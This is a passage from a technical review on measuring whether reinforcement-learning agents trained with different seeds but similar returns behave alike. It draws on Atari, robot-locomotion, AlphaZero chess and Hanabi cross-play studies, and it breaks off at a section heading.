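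Comparing agents at each time step exaggerates differences in timing. If one agent waits for a step and then follows another down the same corridor, it stays one metre behind and scores as badly as an agent that takes the other corridor. Two robots with the same gait can also look very different if they start on different feet. *Dynamic time warping* reduces this problem by stretching one sequence to line it up with the other, but it also hides timing differences that may matter, such as braking a second late.

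In cooperative games, researchers can also swap partners between runs and see whether the score drops, a test called cross-play.

### Hand-chosen behaviour descriptors

A *behaviour descriptor* reduces an episode to a few numbers that an expert considers important. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, mention an agent's final position in a maze and the share of time each of a robot's feet touches the ground. The distance between two agents is then the distance between their descriptors:

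D = ‖b₁ − b₂‖

Descriptors need only recordings of behaviour, so they work even when the experimenter can't inspect the policies. They are easy to interpret, but they miss everything outside the chosen features. For example, a two-legged robot that hops on both feet together and one that walks by alternating feet can both have each foot on the ground 50% of the time, which gives them the same descriptor, (0.5, 0.5). Recording how often both feet touch the ground at once would distinguish the two gaits.

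Fu and colleagues used passing order as a descriptor of football policies after a more general measure failed. That measure scored groups of policies by how widely their states were spread out. One group of four used four distinct passing strategies and scored 0.0378. Another kept passing to the same player but scored slightly higher, 0.0397, because differences in the players' shooting positions dominated the score. The researchers then recorded which player was nearest the ball throughout each winning episode, removed the moments when the ball was between players, and merged repeats. They treated two policies as the same if the resulting lists of players matched. By this count, groups of four ordinary PPO agents averaged 2.7 distinct passing routes in a three-against-one attack.

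The table shows the measures for both corridor examples, assuming the agents always take their usual actions and would walk forward in either corridor.

| Measure | Opposite corridors | Same corridor, different buttons |
|---|---|---|
| Action agreement | 90% | 0% |
| KL divergence | Infinite | Infinite |
| Total variation, states | 0.9 | 0 |
| Total variation, state-action pairs | 1 | 1 |
| Wasserstein distance, positions | 0.9 m | 0 m |
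| Average gap in position over time | 0.9 m | 0 m |
| Difference in final position | 0 m | 0 m |

Which row to use depends on the purpose. The last row is enough for someone who only cares whether a robot arrives, but if one corridor is full of people, the state-based measures are more relevant because they reflect which route the robot takes. The agents that press different buttons are equivalent only while those buttons have the same effect, and a software update could change what B does.

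### A formal definition of behavioural consistency

To define consistency as a property of a training algorithm, Hussing and colleagues take their formula for the distance between two policies, given in the first section, and average it over pairs of runs:

V(A) = E over π₁, π₂ ~ A of [ E over s ~ μ of D(π₁(·|s), π₂(·|s)) ]

A is the algorithm, and π₁ and π₂ are the policies from two independent runs of it. As before, μ is the average occupancy of the policies that A produces. Despite the name, a lower value means more consistent behaviour, and 0 means perfect consistency.

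To estimate V, the researchers trained ten policies per task with different seeds and recorded 20 rollouts of each. They pooled the states from these rollouts, computed the symmetric KL divergence between each pair of policies on those states, and averaged over all pairs. On their simulated robots, they found an average of about 1 was an important threshold for similar behaviour over many steps.

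They give two caveats. First, the reference states depend on the algorithm, so two algorithms may be scored on different states. An algorithm whose agents keep to a straight corridor could score better than one whose agents pass many junctions, even if the corridor agents would disagree just as much at those junctions. An experimenter could compare two algorithms in the same situations by scoring them on states pooled from both.

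Second, as noted earlier, an algorithm that always outputs the same constant policy gets a perfect score.

The definition also has the same weaknesses as comparing actions. Suppose half of an algorithm's runs go left at the fork and half go right. Let D be 1 when the actions differ and 0 when they match. Two randomly chosen runs disagree at the fork half the time, and the fork has a weight of 0.1, so V is only 0.05.

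Pooling can also exaggerate differences. With ten runs, 80% of the states used to compare any two policies come from the other eight runs. If the runs take different routes, many of those states may be ones that neither policy visits. Zhang, by contrast, samples only states that could occur under both policies. At the fork, the starting square is the only such state, so agreement would be 0%. It therefore helps to report agreement separately for states that both policies visit, states that only one visits, and states that neither visits.

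### A test protocol

Before looking at the results, the experimenter should fix the return margin, the behavioural measure, the reference states, the number of rollouts and the rule for choosing checkpoints. Otherwise it is easy to find a measure that makes the agents look alike, or one that makes them look different. The experimenter should also decide beforehand whether mirror-image policies count as different. If they don't, the experimenter can measure the distance from the first policy to the second and to the second's mirror image, and keep the smaller value.

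The first step is to establish that the returns match. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains a standard method called the *two one-sided tests* procedure. The researcher sets upper and lower limits based on the smallest difference that would matter, then tests whether the data rule out differences beyond either limit. *Combining difference and equivalence test results in spatial maps* describes an equivalent method that uses a confidence interval. At the usual 5% error rate, the returns match if the whole 90% interval for their difference lies within the limits.

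Suppose the margin is 5 points and the observed difference is 1 point. With a standard error of 2, the 90% interval runs from about −2.3 to 4.3, which is within the margin, so the returns match. If the standard error were 4 instead, the interval would run from about −5.6 to 7.6, and the returns could differ by more than the margin.

The next step is to measure how much each policy varies from one rollout to the next. Flageat and colleagues ran each policy 256 times and found that the variation depends heavily on the source of noise. For policies trained with the soft actor-critic algorithm to control a simulated four-legged "ant", the typical deviation in return was 1.7 when only the starting state varied and 119 when noise also disturbed the actions. A baseline from one setting may therefore be useless in another.

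They also computed the distance between the descriptors of every two rollouts and reported how much those distances varied. That figure would be zero if every two rollouts were exactly 5 units apart, so the average distance makes a better baseline. The experimenter can then calculate:

excess = B − (W₁ + W₂)/2

B is the average distance between a rollout of one policy and a rollout of the other. W₁ and W₂ are the average distances between two separate rollouts of the first policy and of the second. The excess is B minus the mean of W₁ and W₂, and its expected value is 0 if the two policies produce the same distribution of episodes. If B is 12, W₁ is 10 and W₂ is 8, the excess is 3, so most of the distance between the agents comes from variation between rollouts of the same policy.

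In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, a study of robot arms trained by imitation, two tests of the same checkpoint differed by an average of 2 successes out of 10. Chance alone would produce an average difference of about 1.8 for a policy that succeeds half the time. Scores of 5 out of 10 for one seed and 7 for another are therefore little evidence that the seeds differ.

Comparing two checkpoints a few updates apart in the same run gives another useful baseline, because a single update can change a network's preferred action in many states (*policy churn*).

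The test should also include a pair of policies that the experimenter knows to be different. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* explains that a medical trial may find no difference because it has too few patients, or because it could not have detected a real difference. The same can happen with agents. For the fork, the experimenter could program one agent to turn left and another to turn right. A test based on final position would give this pair a distance of 0, which shows that it can't detect the choice of corridor. The experimenter can also pair a policy with an exact copy of itself to check that the test doesn't report a difference where none exists. The excess for that pair should be close to 0.

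The uncertainty calculation should treat each run, rather than each pair of runs, as the unit of data. Ten runs give 45 pairs, but the pairs are not independent. Each run appears in nine of them, so one unusual run can make 20% of the pairs look different. If each distance is the sum of one contribution from each run in the pair, treating the 45 pairs as independent makes the error bars three times too narrow.

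One solution is the *bootstrap*, which Patterson and colleagues recommend as the default for comparing returns. Here, the experimenter draws ten runs at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and averages the distances between them. The experimenter should leave out pairs of a run and its own copy, because their distance is zero by construction. After perhaps 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages gives an approximate confidence interval.

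The average pairwise distance can hide how the runs are grouped. For example, ten runs might split into two groups of five, with identical behaviour inside each group and a distance of 1 between the groups. Then 25 of the 45 pairs have a distance of 1 and the rest have a distance of 0, so the average is 0.56. Ten runs that are all 0.56 apart have the same average. A table of all the pairwise distances would show whether the runs form groups.

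### What a small number of runs can miss

Suppose ten runs all behave alike and none shows some unwanted behaviour. How common could that behaviour still be among future runs? If a share p of runs show it, the chance that ten independent runs all lack it is (1 − p)¹⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 26%, so with 95% confidence the experimenter can rule out only rates above that. The general formula for n runs is:

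highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without the behaviour | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

For larger numbers of runs n, 3/n is a good approximation. A behaviour that appears in one run out of 512 has a 2% chance of appearing among ten runs. An experimenter would need about 1,530 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

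These figures hold only if the test detects the behaviour in every run that has it. If an affected agent shows it in one episode out of 100, 20 rollouts will miss it 82% of the time. More rollouts make a miss less likely, but they can't replace additional runs.

Patterson and colleagues describe a real case in which deep Q-learning performed very badly in about 5% of runs on a simple navigation task. At that rate, ten runs had a 60% chance of including no failures. Bootstrapping ten successful runs wouldn't reveal the problem, because resampling can't produce a failure that isn't in the data. In this example, they found that about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals, and 30 for a good estimate of the average.

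Some rare failures were distinctive behaviours. In a task where agents had to walk past a cliff, a few learned to jump off it in every episode, and others stayed in a corner. Some researchers report averages that leave out the best and worst quarter of runs. This makes scores more stable but would remove these agents from the results.

Patterson and colleagues suggest using *tolerance intervals* to describe the range of results an algorithm produces. A tolerance interval should contain a chosen share of all future runs, not just the average. The same method works for a behavioural score, such as a robot's average foot contact. Without assumptions about the shape of the distribution, it takes 46 runs to say with 95% confidence that the range from the lowest to the highest result covers at least 90% of future runs.

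### Why failing to find a difference does not establish sameness

A statistical test that finds no significant difference may have too little data to detect one. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* calls it a fundamental misinterpretation to read such a result as "no difference". Read that way, a test based on two runs and a handful of rollouts would count almost any two policies as the same.

Two separately trained networks almost never have exactly the same action probabilities, so a significance test with enough data will detect a difference, however trivial. An equivalence test can instead assess whether the difference is too small to matter, if the experimenter sets a margin for behaviour as well as for return.

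Suppose the margin for the excess distance is 0.06. In a small experiment, the estimate is 0.04 and the 90% interval runs from −0.02 to 0.10. The interval includes 0, so the difference isn't significant, but it also extends past the margin, so the agents may differ by more than the experimenter would accept. In a larger experiment, the estimate is again 0.04, but the interval runs from 0.03 to 0.05. The agents are detectably different because the interval excludes 0, but they are alike enough by the standard set in advance because the whole interval is within the margin.

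Choosing the margin is the hard part. A KL divergence of 0.06 has no obvious practical meaning, whereas a descriptor such as "metres from the nearest person" might have a safety limit. For an abstract measure, the pair known to differ provides a scale. If two visibly different gaits have an excess distance of 0.5, a margin of 0.4 would be too large. The experimenter could also change one policy in small steps until its behaviour becomes unacceptable, and set the margin below the distance at which that happens.

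An equivalence result also applies only to the states in the test. Opposite responses to the one-in-100,000 emergency from the previous section would add at most 0.00001 to two agents' average disagreement, far less than any reasonable margin. A test set of 2,000 states drawn independently from their normal occupancy would have about a 2% chance of including the emergency. To find out whether the agents handle it alike, the experimenter has to start episodes in that emergency.

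## Repeated training runs in Atari, robot simulation and chess

Testing whether agents with similar returns behave alike requires several training runs, matched returns and a measure of behaviour. Few experiments have all three. Many older experiments recorded only scores, and those that measured behaviour often compared agents of unequal skill.

### Scores in five Atari games

Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, trained agents on Beam Rider, Breakout, Qbert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They used three algorithms (A2C, ACKTR and PPO), with ten seeds for each combination of algorithm and game. Each of the 150 agents played 100 games, and the researchers recorded the final scores.

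In one combination, the ten agents had similar score distributions, but each was wide. Anyone who ran each agent for only a few games could have mistaken this spread for a difference between seeds.

PPO agents averaged 209.3 points in Breakout over 1,000 games, with a standard error of 3.2. Individual games varied much more, with a standard deviation that works out at about 100 points. The scores covered nearly the whole range possible on the first level.

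The A2C agents' scores in Qbert clustered in two ranges, and their average of 2,425 was one of the least common scores. Individual agents' scores also formed two clusters. ACKTR and PPO agents did not show this pattern, so the game is probably not the cause. In Space Invaders, two clusters appeared only when the researchers pooled the scores of all ten agents, which suggests that some runs produced stronger agents than others.

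Clary and colleagues measured neither actions nor states, and they did not match returns, so their results don't establish that the seed changes behaviour. Two peaks in the scores suggest that games fall into two kinds, perhaps because the agent sometimes fails to pass an obstacle, but scores can't show what the agent did differently.

The results show why matching agents by average return is not enough. Agents with equal averages can have different spreads of outcomes, and a plot of all the scores would show this before anyone measured behaviour.

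### Variation within a single policy

Flageat and colleagues measured behaviour by rolling out each robot policy 256 times and comparing how long each foot touched the ground in each rollout. They also trained each algorithm with ten seeds, so the study looks like a comparison between runs.

The measure captures variation within each policy's own rollouts, not differences between policies trained from different seeds. The researchers calculated a separate spread for each policy, and used the ten seeds only to average these spreads and put a confidence interval around the result. If ten runs produced walkers with ten different but perfectly regular gaits, every policy would have a spread of zero, and the measure would indicate perfect reproducibility.

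According to the study, even a single policy can earn similar returns while behaving differently from one episode to the next. It gives the example of an imaginary kitchen robot that changes its route to the ingredients at random but still completes the task. People in the kitchen can't predict where the robot will go, even though breakfast may be equally good every day.

The measured spreads are still useful as a baseline, but they depend on the algorithm and the robot as well as on the source of noise. For the ant with noisy actions, the typical deviation was 119 with soft actor-critic, as noted earlier, but only 0.87 with *evolution strategies*, which make random changes to a policy's weights and move towards the changes that score well. A gap of 50 points between two ants would therefore be striking with evolution strategies but unremarkable with soft actor-critic. On a simulated half-cheetah,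 the figures were much closer, at 210 and 182.

The researchers also tested a version of evolution strategies that rewarded steady returns as well as high ones. This version also made the ant's foot contact steadier, although it didn't reward steady contact. Evolution strategies had a weaker behavioural advantage on other tasks.

### States visited in eight Atari games

In a 2025 experiment, researchers trained five PPO agents on each of eight Atari games, changing only the seed, and recorded each agent playing its game 30 times. They drew 5,000 screen images per agent and compressed each image to 50 numbers. For each game, they pooled the five agents' images and used a clustering algorithm to group similar ones.

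An agent's occupancy was the share of its images in each group. The table gives the total variation distance between agents' occupancies with 50 groups. Agents are numbered from highest score to lowest.

| Game | Distance between pairs of agents |
|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.05 for every pair |
| Enduro | 0.08 to 0.13 |
| KungFuMaster | 0.16 to 0.22 among agents 1–4; 0.69 to 0.79 from agent 5 |
| Pong | 0.07 to 0.25 among agents 1–4; 0.57 to 0.77 from agent 5 |
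| Qbert | 0.03 between agents 1 and 3; 0.59 to 0.84 for all other pairs |
| Alien | 0.36 to 0.84 |
| Breakout | 0.69 to 0.83 |
| Boxing | 0.15 to 0.99 |

The distances between the Freeway agents are no larger than sampling error would produce. Two independent samples of 5,000 images from the same agent would differ by about 0.06 if the images were spread evenly over 50 groups, and by about 0.11 with 200 groups. The agents were about 0.05 apart with 50 groups and 0.10 apart with 200. Their scores were also close, from 21.3 to 22.0, so these agents had similar returns and visited similar states.

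Freeway leaves little room for variety, though, since the player guides a chicken up the screen across lanes of traffic. The measure may also miss some variety, because the cars take up far more of the image than the chicken and move the same way whatever the agent does. But the agents' action probabilities were also close, which is better evidence that they had learned the same behaviour.

In Qbert, by contrast, agents with equal scores did not all behave alike. The player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing their colours, and can visit the cubes in many orders. The three best agents had the same score. Agents 1 and 3 visited almost the same states, but agent 2 was 0.74 away from both. The pattern held when the researchers divided the images into 200 groups, with a distance of 0.11 between agents 1 and 3 and 0.85 between agent 2 and the other two.

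This is close to the return-matched comparison the question requires, but it covers only three agents in one game. The researchers also didn't report how far apart two sets of games by the same agent would be, but the small distance between agents 1 and 3 makes it less likely that random variation between games explains the large distances.

The Pong agents also had similar scores, but agent 5 saw a different mix of states from the others. It concentrated its time as much as an agent that split its time equally among 20 of the 50 groups of states would. The equivalent number for the other four agents was 36 to 44.

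In several other games, the returns differed too much for a fair test. Breakout scores ranged from 41 to 344, and KungFuMaster scores from 3,600 to 37,453. An agent that loses early never sees the later parts of a game, so its occupancy must differ from a stronger agent's. In KungFuMaster, the weakest agent accounted for all the large distances.

The researchers found that games with more varied scores also had more varied states, and concluded that differences in experience contribute substantially to differences in score. The effect probably runs in both directions, because an agent can't learn to play a part of the game it never reaches, and playing badly keeps it from reaching that part.

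#### Running one agent's networks on another agent's states

PPO trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates values. The researchers then gave each agent's observations to the actors and critics of the other four. For each pair of agents, they computed the KL divergence between the two actors' action probabilities, and they measured how much the two critics' estimates typically differed.

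In Freeway and Enduro, the networks gave nearly the same outputs on another agent's states as on their own. In Boxing, the KL divergence was often above 5. It would be 5 if one agent always took an action that the other took with a probability of 0.7%. In Qbert, the critics' estimates could differ by hundreds of points.

Large differences are hard to interpret here because the comparison mixes screens that both agents visit with screens that only one reached.

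#### Starting from the same weights

Different initial weights could have caused the agents to behave differently. To check this, the researchers trained five more agents on each of four games, all starting from identical weights. Only random events during training differed, such as the actions the agents sampled.

The agents still diverged. Qbert scores ranged from 800 to 4,050 and Boxing scores from 91 to 100, while Freeway scores stayed close together. The distances between the agents' states and networks followed the same pattern as before. The Boxing agents had again learned quite different policies despite their similar scores.

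Nagarajan and colleagues had found that changing only the initial weights made Breakout scores vary between runs. Together, the two experiments suggest that either source of randomness alone can make runs diverge, so fixing just one won't make agents behave alike.

### How much a single run changes

An agent can also act differently from a slightly earlier version of itself. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often one training update changes the action that a value-based agent rates highest. Such agents keep an older copy of their network to stabilise learning. The researchers compared the two networks when the copy was exactly one update behind, using states from the agent's stored experience.

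In a typical run of deep Q-learning on Atari, one update changed the preferred action in about 10% of states. More than 50 practitioners had estimated how many updates a change of that size would take, and their median answer was 1,000. Over a training run of ten million updates, the preferred action in an average state changes about a million times. A network learning to recognise handwritten digits changed its answer for an average image about ten times during its whole training.

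The effect appeared in more than one agent design. Across 15 games, each update changed an average of about 9% of preferred actions for one agent and 6% for another with a larger network, a memory and much bigger batches of data. In Pong, each update still changed about 5% of preferred actions late in training, after the score had stopped improving.

#### Churn as a yardstick

These figures give a scale for judging disagreement between runs. Suppose a fifth of the states have two equally good actions and the agent's preference between them is set at random with each update, while its preferences in all other states never change. Two successive versions of the same agent would then disagree in 10% of states, and so would two agents from separate runs that had learned the same values. An experimenter who found 10% disagreement between the runs couldn't attribute any of it to the seed.

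Real preferences may drift instead of flipping at random. Checkpoints 1,000 updates apart could then differ much more than successive ones. A good baseline would therefore compare checkpoints separated by different numbers of updates, all taken while the return is flat. If two separate runs disagree no more than widely separated checkpoints from one run, the seed may have had little effect on the kind of policy they learned.

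Schaul and colleagues compared policies within runs, so their figures don't measure how far apart separate runs end up. Most of their evidence is also about agents that always choose the action with the highest estimated value. Agents that assign probabilities to actions may change more smoothly, although a preliminary test suggested high churn in some agents of this kind too.

#### Why preferences keep changing

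Most changes were between actions with different effects, so buttons that do the same thing do not explain most of the churn. The churn also continued when the researchers froze the data partway through training, so that the data no longer changed with the agent's policy. It fell sharply when they froze most of the network and trained only a linear part.

They concluded that churn probably comes from noisy updates to a deep network, where each update can affect the values of every state and action. A training rule that widens the gaps between action values reduced churn considerably, which supports the earlier argument that small errors change an agent's choice mainly where the best actions are nearly tied.

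The return can stay the same throughout because many policies have equal value. Schaul and colleagues call the set of policies that match a given policy's value in every state its *null space*. They measure its size by the largest disagreement between any two policies in it. For an optimal policy in the five-by-five maze, the size is two-thirds, because moving right and moving up are equally good in two-thirds of the squares outside the goal. Training can keep changing a policy within this set without affecting its return, and separate runs can end with different policies from the set.

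### Gaits and grasps in simulated robots

Simulated robots often have many ways to earn the same reward. *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017) describes three kinds of simulated body that learned to cross obstacle courses, with a reward based mainly on forward speed. The humanoid's behaviour varied considerably across seeds. Some variations came with slower learning or lower final performance, suggesting that those runs had settled on an inferior gait. Others had no such drawback and seemed to be alternative solutions. This is early evidence that agents with similar returns can behave differently, but it rests on a qualitative judgement.

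Unusual gaits can also be a sign of poor training. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) tested a simple algorithm with 100 seeds on a standard set of walking and running tasks. Some runs took longer to reach a high reward. Others found locally optimal gaits, which small adjustments could not improve, though very different gaits would have scored higher. A hundred runs is a large sample for this field, but the study was mainly about scores. Because the unusual gaits earned lower rewards, they don't show whether agents with similar returns behave alike.

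#### What the reward leaves open

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, give a clearer example of a choice that the reward doesn't settle. They trained a four-legged robot to reach a target within six seconds. The main reward, paid only during the last second, was proportional to:

1 / (1 + distance²)

Here, distance is measured from the robot's body to the target. Smaller penalties discourage high motor forces, sudden movements and collisions. None of these terms depends on which way the robot faces, so it can walk forwards, backwards or sideways to the target.

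Each training run produced a robot that walked in a fixed direction, which varied at random between runs. Repeated rollouts of one policy would therefore look consistent, and the variation would show up only with retraining. If the robot had a camera or a gripper at one end, the direction could matter a great deal to the user without affecting the reward.

The robot is nearly symmetrical, so different directions could plausibly earn similar returns, but Rudin and colleagues mention the variation only as an observation. They also found that changing the seed could make a run fail completely, so not every pair of runs would have similar returns.

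Restricting the allowed movements can reduce the variety. Ordonez-Apraez, Agudo and colleagues (2021), in *An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples*, note that a person can move at two metres per second by jogging, jumping or limping. They trained a two-legged and a four-legged robot to move at fixed speeds, guided by a simple model of a weight bouncing on a spring. An episode ended whenever the height or velocity of the robot's centre of mass strayed too far from the model's.

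With this restriction, gaits varied less across five seeds, because the changed task ruled out many gaits that the original goal would have allowed. The robots also developed regular, coordinated steps, although the researchers had not specified how the legs should work together. A designer could set the walking direction in the same way, but would first have to notice that it varies.

#### Different ways to insert a peg

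*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that robot-arm policies trained with different seeds behaved substantially differently. When inserting a peg into a hole, some policies turned the peg by dropping it above the hole and grasping it again. This worked in simulation but required precise timing, so it was likely to fail on a real robot.

The researchers therefore trained several policies and kept the one that succeeded most often when they added noise to its actions. Success rates in the ordinary simulator could not have screened out the drop-and-catch method, because it worked there. The researchers don't present this as a return-matched comparison, but it is a practical reason to look at how each run solves a task before choosing one.

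#### Comparing actions at similar returns

*SR-Reward* (2025) compared the actions of two policies that controlled a simulated hand opening a door and had comparable average returns. It gave both policies the same observations from 50 recorded episodes and plotted the actions each proposed. The two sets of actions matched closely in every dimension. A study of seeds could use the same test to compare agents with matched returns.

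However, the policies were trained with different rewards, so the result is not direct evidence about seeds. Both policies also learned from a fixed set of recorded data, and the test observations came from that data. Agents that collect their own experience have more opportunity to diverge in behavior, as with the three cheetah gaits that Hussing and colleagues recorded. Repeating the door test with several seeds, first on fixed data and then with agents that collect their own, would show how much of the agreement comes from sharing data.

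### Chess openings across four runs of AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its neural network takes a position, assigns a probability to each move and estimates who will win. During play, a search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations. Training then adjusts the network's probabilities towards the moves the search favoured.

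*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) compared networks trained with different seeds after a million training steps. One comparison used the Ruy Lopez, a common opening in which White's bishop attacks a black knight on the third move. The table shows how likely four networks were to choose each of three replies for Black.

| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
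|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 (the Berlin defence) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| Bishop to c5 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Runs 1 and 4 strongly prefer the pawn move, while runs 2 and 3 strongly prefer the Berlin defence. The overlap between two networks is the sum, over all moves, of the smaller of their two probabilities. It is at least 91% within each pair of runs. Between the pairs, it is less than 20%, even if the networks agree perfectly on the moves missing from the table.

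McGrath and colleagues consider the split unsurprising because there is no major difference between the two main replies in chess theory. Human players long thought the Berlin defence slightly worse before coming to this view. AlphaZero's training may help to explain why each network so strongly favours one reply. The search starts from the network's current move probabilities, and the network then learns from the search, so a small early lead for one of two equally good moves could grow.

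This measures behaviour directly, and the options are close to equal in value. But that judgement of their value comes from chess theory, not from matches between the four networks. The probabilities also describe the network before any search, and the full program could choose a different move after searching.

#### What recurred

Other parts of the learning process were much more consistent. At the start of training, the network gives roughly equal probability to White's 20 possible first moves. McGrath and colleagues measured how varied these preferences were at the end of three runs and found entropies of 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits, equivalent to an even choice among about seven or eight moves. Networks with similar entropy could still prefer different moves.

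The networks also learned standard openings in a short period. Between about 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, AlphaZero began to favour moving the king's pawn or queen's pawn two squares. The total probability it gave to the four most common human replies to the king's-pawn opening rose from 20% to 80%. The paper's appendix follows opening positions through four runs and gives further examples of this rapid shift.

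The researchers found similar consistency inside the networks. They trained simple linear models to predict human chess concepts, such as whether a player could capture the opponent's queen, from the network's internal activity. When they repeated this for a second run, each concept appeared at nearly the same point in training and in nearly the same layers. Two runs can therefore learn similar things about chess and still prefer different moves when two moves are about equally good.

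McGrath and colleagues chose the Ruy Lopez position to illustrate how preferences can differ, so the result doesn't show how often AlphaZero networks disagree across chess as a whole. Four runs are also too few to establish how often training leads to each reply. Two of the four led to the Berlin defence, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 93% for its long-run share.

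## Pairing partners from separate training runs

In a cooperative game, an agent's score depends partly on its partner, so researchers can compare training runs by swapping partners between them. They pair one player from each of two runs (*cross-play*) and compare the score with the one each player gets with its own training partner (*self-play*). If the two runs learned compatible strategies, swapping partners doesn't lower the score.

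### The lever game

Hu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a game of ten levers. Two players who can't communicate each pull one lever. Both get 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. In self-play training, one program controls both players, so it soon settles on a lever and scores 1 every time. The levers are identical, so the choice is arbitrary. Players from two separate runs therefore match only one time in ten, for an average cross-play score of 0.1.

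Every run earns a return of exactly 1 in self-play. The runs learned different *conventions*, meaning arbitrary shared solutions to a coordination problem, but this becomes visible only when agents from separate runs are paired.

With more than two runs, the results form a square grid, with each run's self-play score on the diagonal and the cross-play scores in the other cells. Subtracting the average cross-play score from the average self-play score gives the average loss in score from swapping partners, which is 0.9 in the lever game.

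The test works poorly in competitive games such as chess. MacQueen and Wright (2023) explain in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* that when two players' scores always add up to the same total, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum score against any opponent. Two AlphaZero agents trained close to equilibrium in separate runs could therefore prefer different replies to the Ruy Lopez and still do as well against each other as against themselves. Cooperative games offer no such guarantee. Suppose two players score only when they pull the same lever. If one has learned to pull lever A and the other lever B, both get nothing, although each choice was optimal in training.

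### Hanabi

Most of the evidence comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. Players try to build a stack of each colour in ascending order, scoring a point for each card they place, up to 25. The game is difficult because players can see their partners' cards but not their own.

On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out all the matching cards in a partner's hand, as in "your first and third cards are red". Each hint uses one of eight tokens, and the players recover one when they discard a card or complete a stack. They lose a life if they play a card out of order, and the game ends when they have lost three.

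In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculate that players can give at most 29 hints in a game. This is too few to identify both the colour and the number of all 25 cards they need, so good players give hints that imply more than they state. A person whose partner points out a single red card may guess that it is playable, because the partner would have little reason to mention it otherwise. Agents that train together can use a much stranger code, in which "red" could mean "play your first card", whatever colour that card is, as long as both players have learned the same code.

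Bard and colleagues trained 50 two-player agents independently with an actor-critic method. About a third of them got stuck below 15 points. The researchers took the ten best, all of which scored at least 20 in self-play, and had them play 1,000 games in each pairing. Scores dropped sharply in the mixed pairs, and some agents scored almost nothing with any partner from another run.

Bard and colleagues also counted how agents responded to each kind of hint. In one run, a player who received a colour hint discarded its fourth card about 40% of the time, whichever colour the hint named, compared with 10% of turns overall. In another run, the colour named in the hint indicated which card to play. They note that runs with similar final scores could learn very different conventions. These counts are stronger evidence than the cross-play scores alone because they show what the agents did differently.

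The scoring rule also penalizes mistakes heavily. In this experiment, a pair that lost its third life scored zero, however many cards it had already placed. Three bad plays are enough to cause this, so a score near zero doesn't mean that two agents disagreed about nearly everything.

### Equal self-play scores, very different cross-play scores

Hu and colleagues ran a larger test with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the best reinforcement-learning method for Hanabi. They compared SAD with three variants, which added a technique called Other-Play, an auxiliary prediction task, or both. They trained 12 models with each method and had every pair of models from the same method play 10,000 games.

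| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD + Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD + auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD + both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

The self-play averages are all within 0.16 points of one another, so they don't indicate the differences in the next column. In one pair of SAD models, the first player used a hint of a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

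#### How Other-Play works

Other-Play changes self-play training so that codes based on arbitrary labels stop working. In Hanabi it has four steps:

1. The researcher lists the relabellings that leave the game unchanged. Here they are the 5! = 120 ways to rearrange the colours.
2. At the start of each training game, the program draws one relabelling at random for each player, so that one player's red may be the other's green.
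3. Each player sees the cards and gives hints through its own relabelling. If one player hints "red", the other may receive the hint "green", but it still points to the same cards.
4. The program updates the policy from the final score as usual.

A code such as "red means play your first card" fails under this training because the partner is equally likely to see any of the five colours, but the hint still conveys its literal content.

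Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest expected return J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play instead maximises:

average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

Here φ is a random relabelling. Relabelling both players the same way doesn't change their score, so only the mismatch between their labels matters. Hu and colleagues use this to prove that the Other-Play score equals the score of two players who each pick a relabelling independently. Other-Play therefore trains directly on the cross-play score that separate runs would get if they differed only in how they broke the game's symmetries.

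In a second version of the lever game, nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine, so agents from two separate runs choose the same lever one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. Other-Play shuffles the nine identical levers but not the tenth, because its reward is different. Its agents therefore choose the tenth lever and score 0.9 with any partner trained in the same way, a tenth less than self-play agents score with their own training partners.

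In Hanabi, Other-Play raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 and left the self-play score almost unchanged. The remaining gap of nearly 9 points between self-play and cross-play comes at least partly from conventions that don't depend on a particular colour. One agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", so rearranging the colours can't disrupt its convention.

#### The auxiliary task

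The auxiliary task was to predict whether a card was playable, safe to discard or still unknown. On its own, it raised the cross-play score to 17.65, a bigger gain than Other-Play's. It did so without relabelling or new partners. Hu and colleagues suggest that it encouraged agents to act on the literal information in hints.

Adding Other-Play to the auxiliary task raised the score to 22.07, but much of this further gain depends on a single model. Without the worst model in each group, the auxiliary task alone scored 21.09 and the combination 22.49 (last column of the table).

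### How much of the gap comes from the seed?

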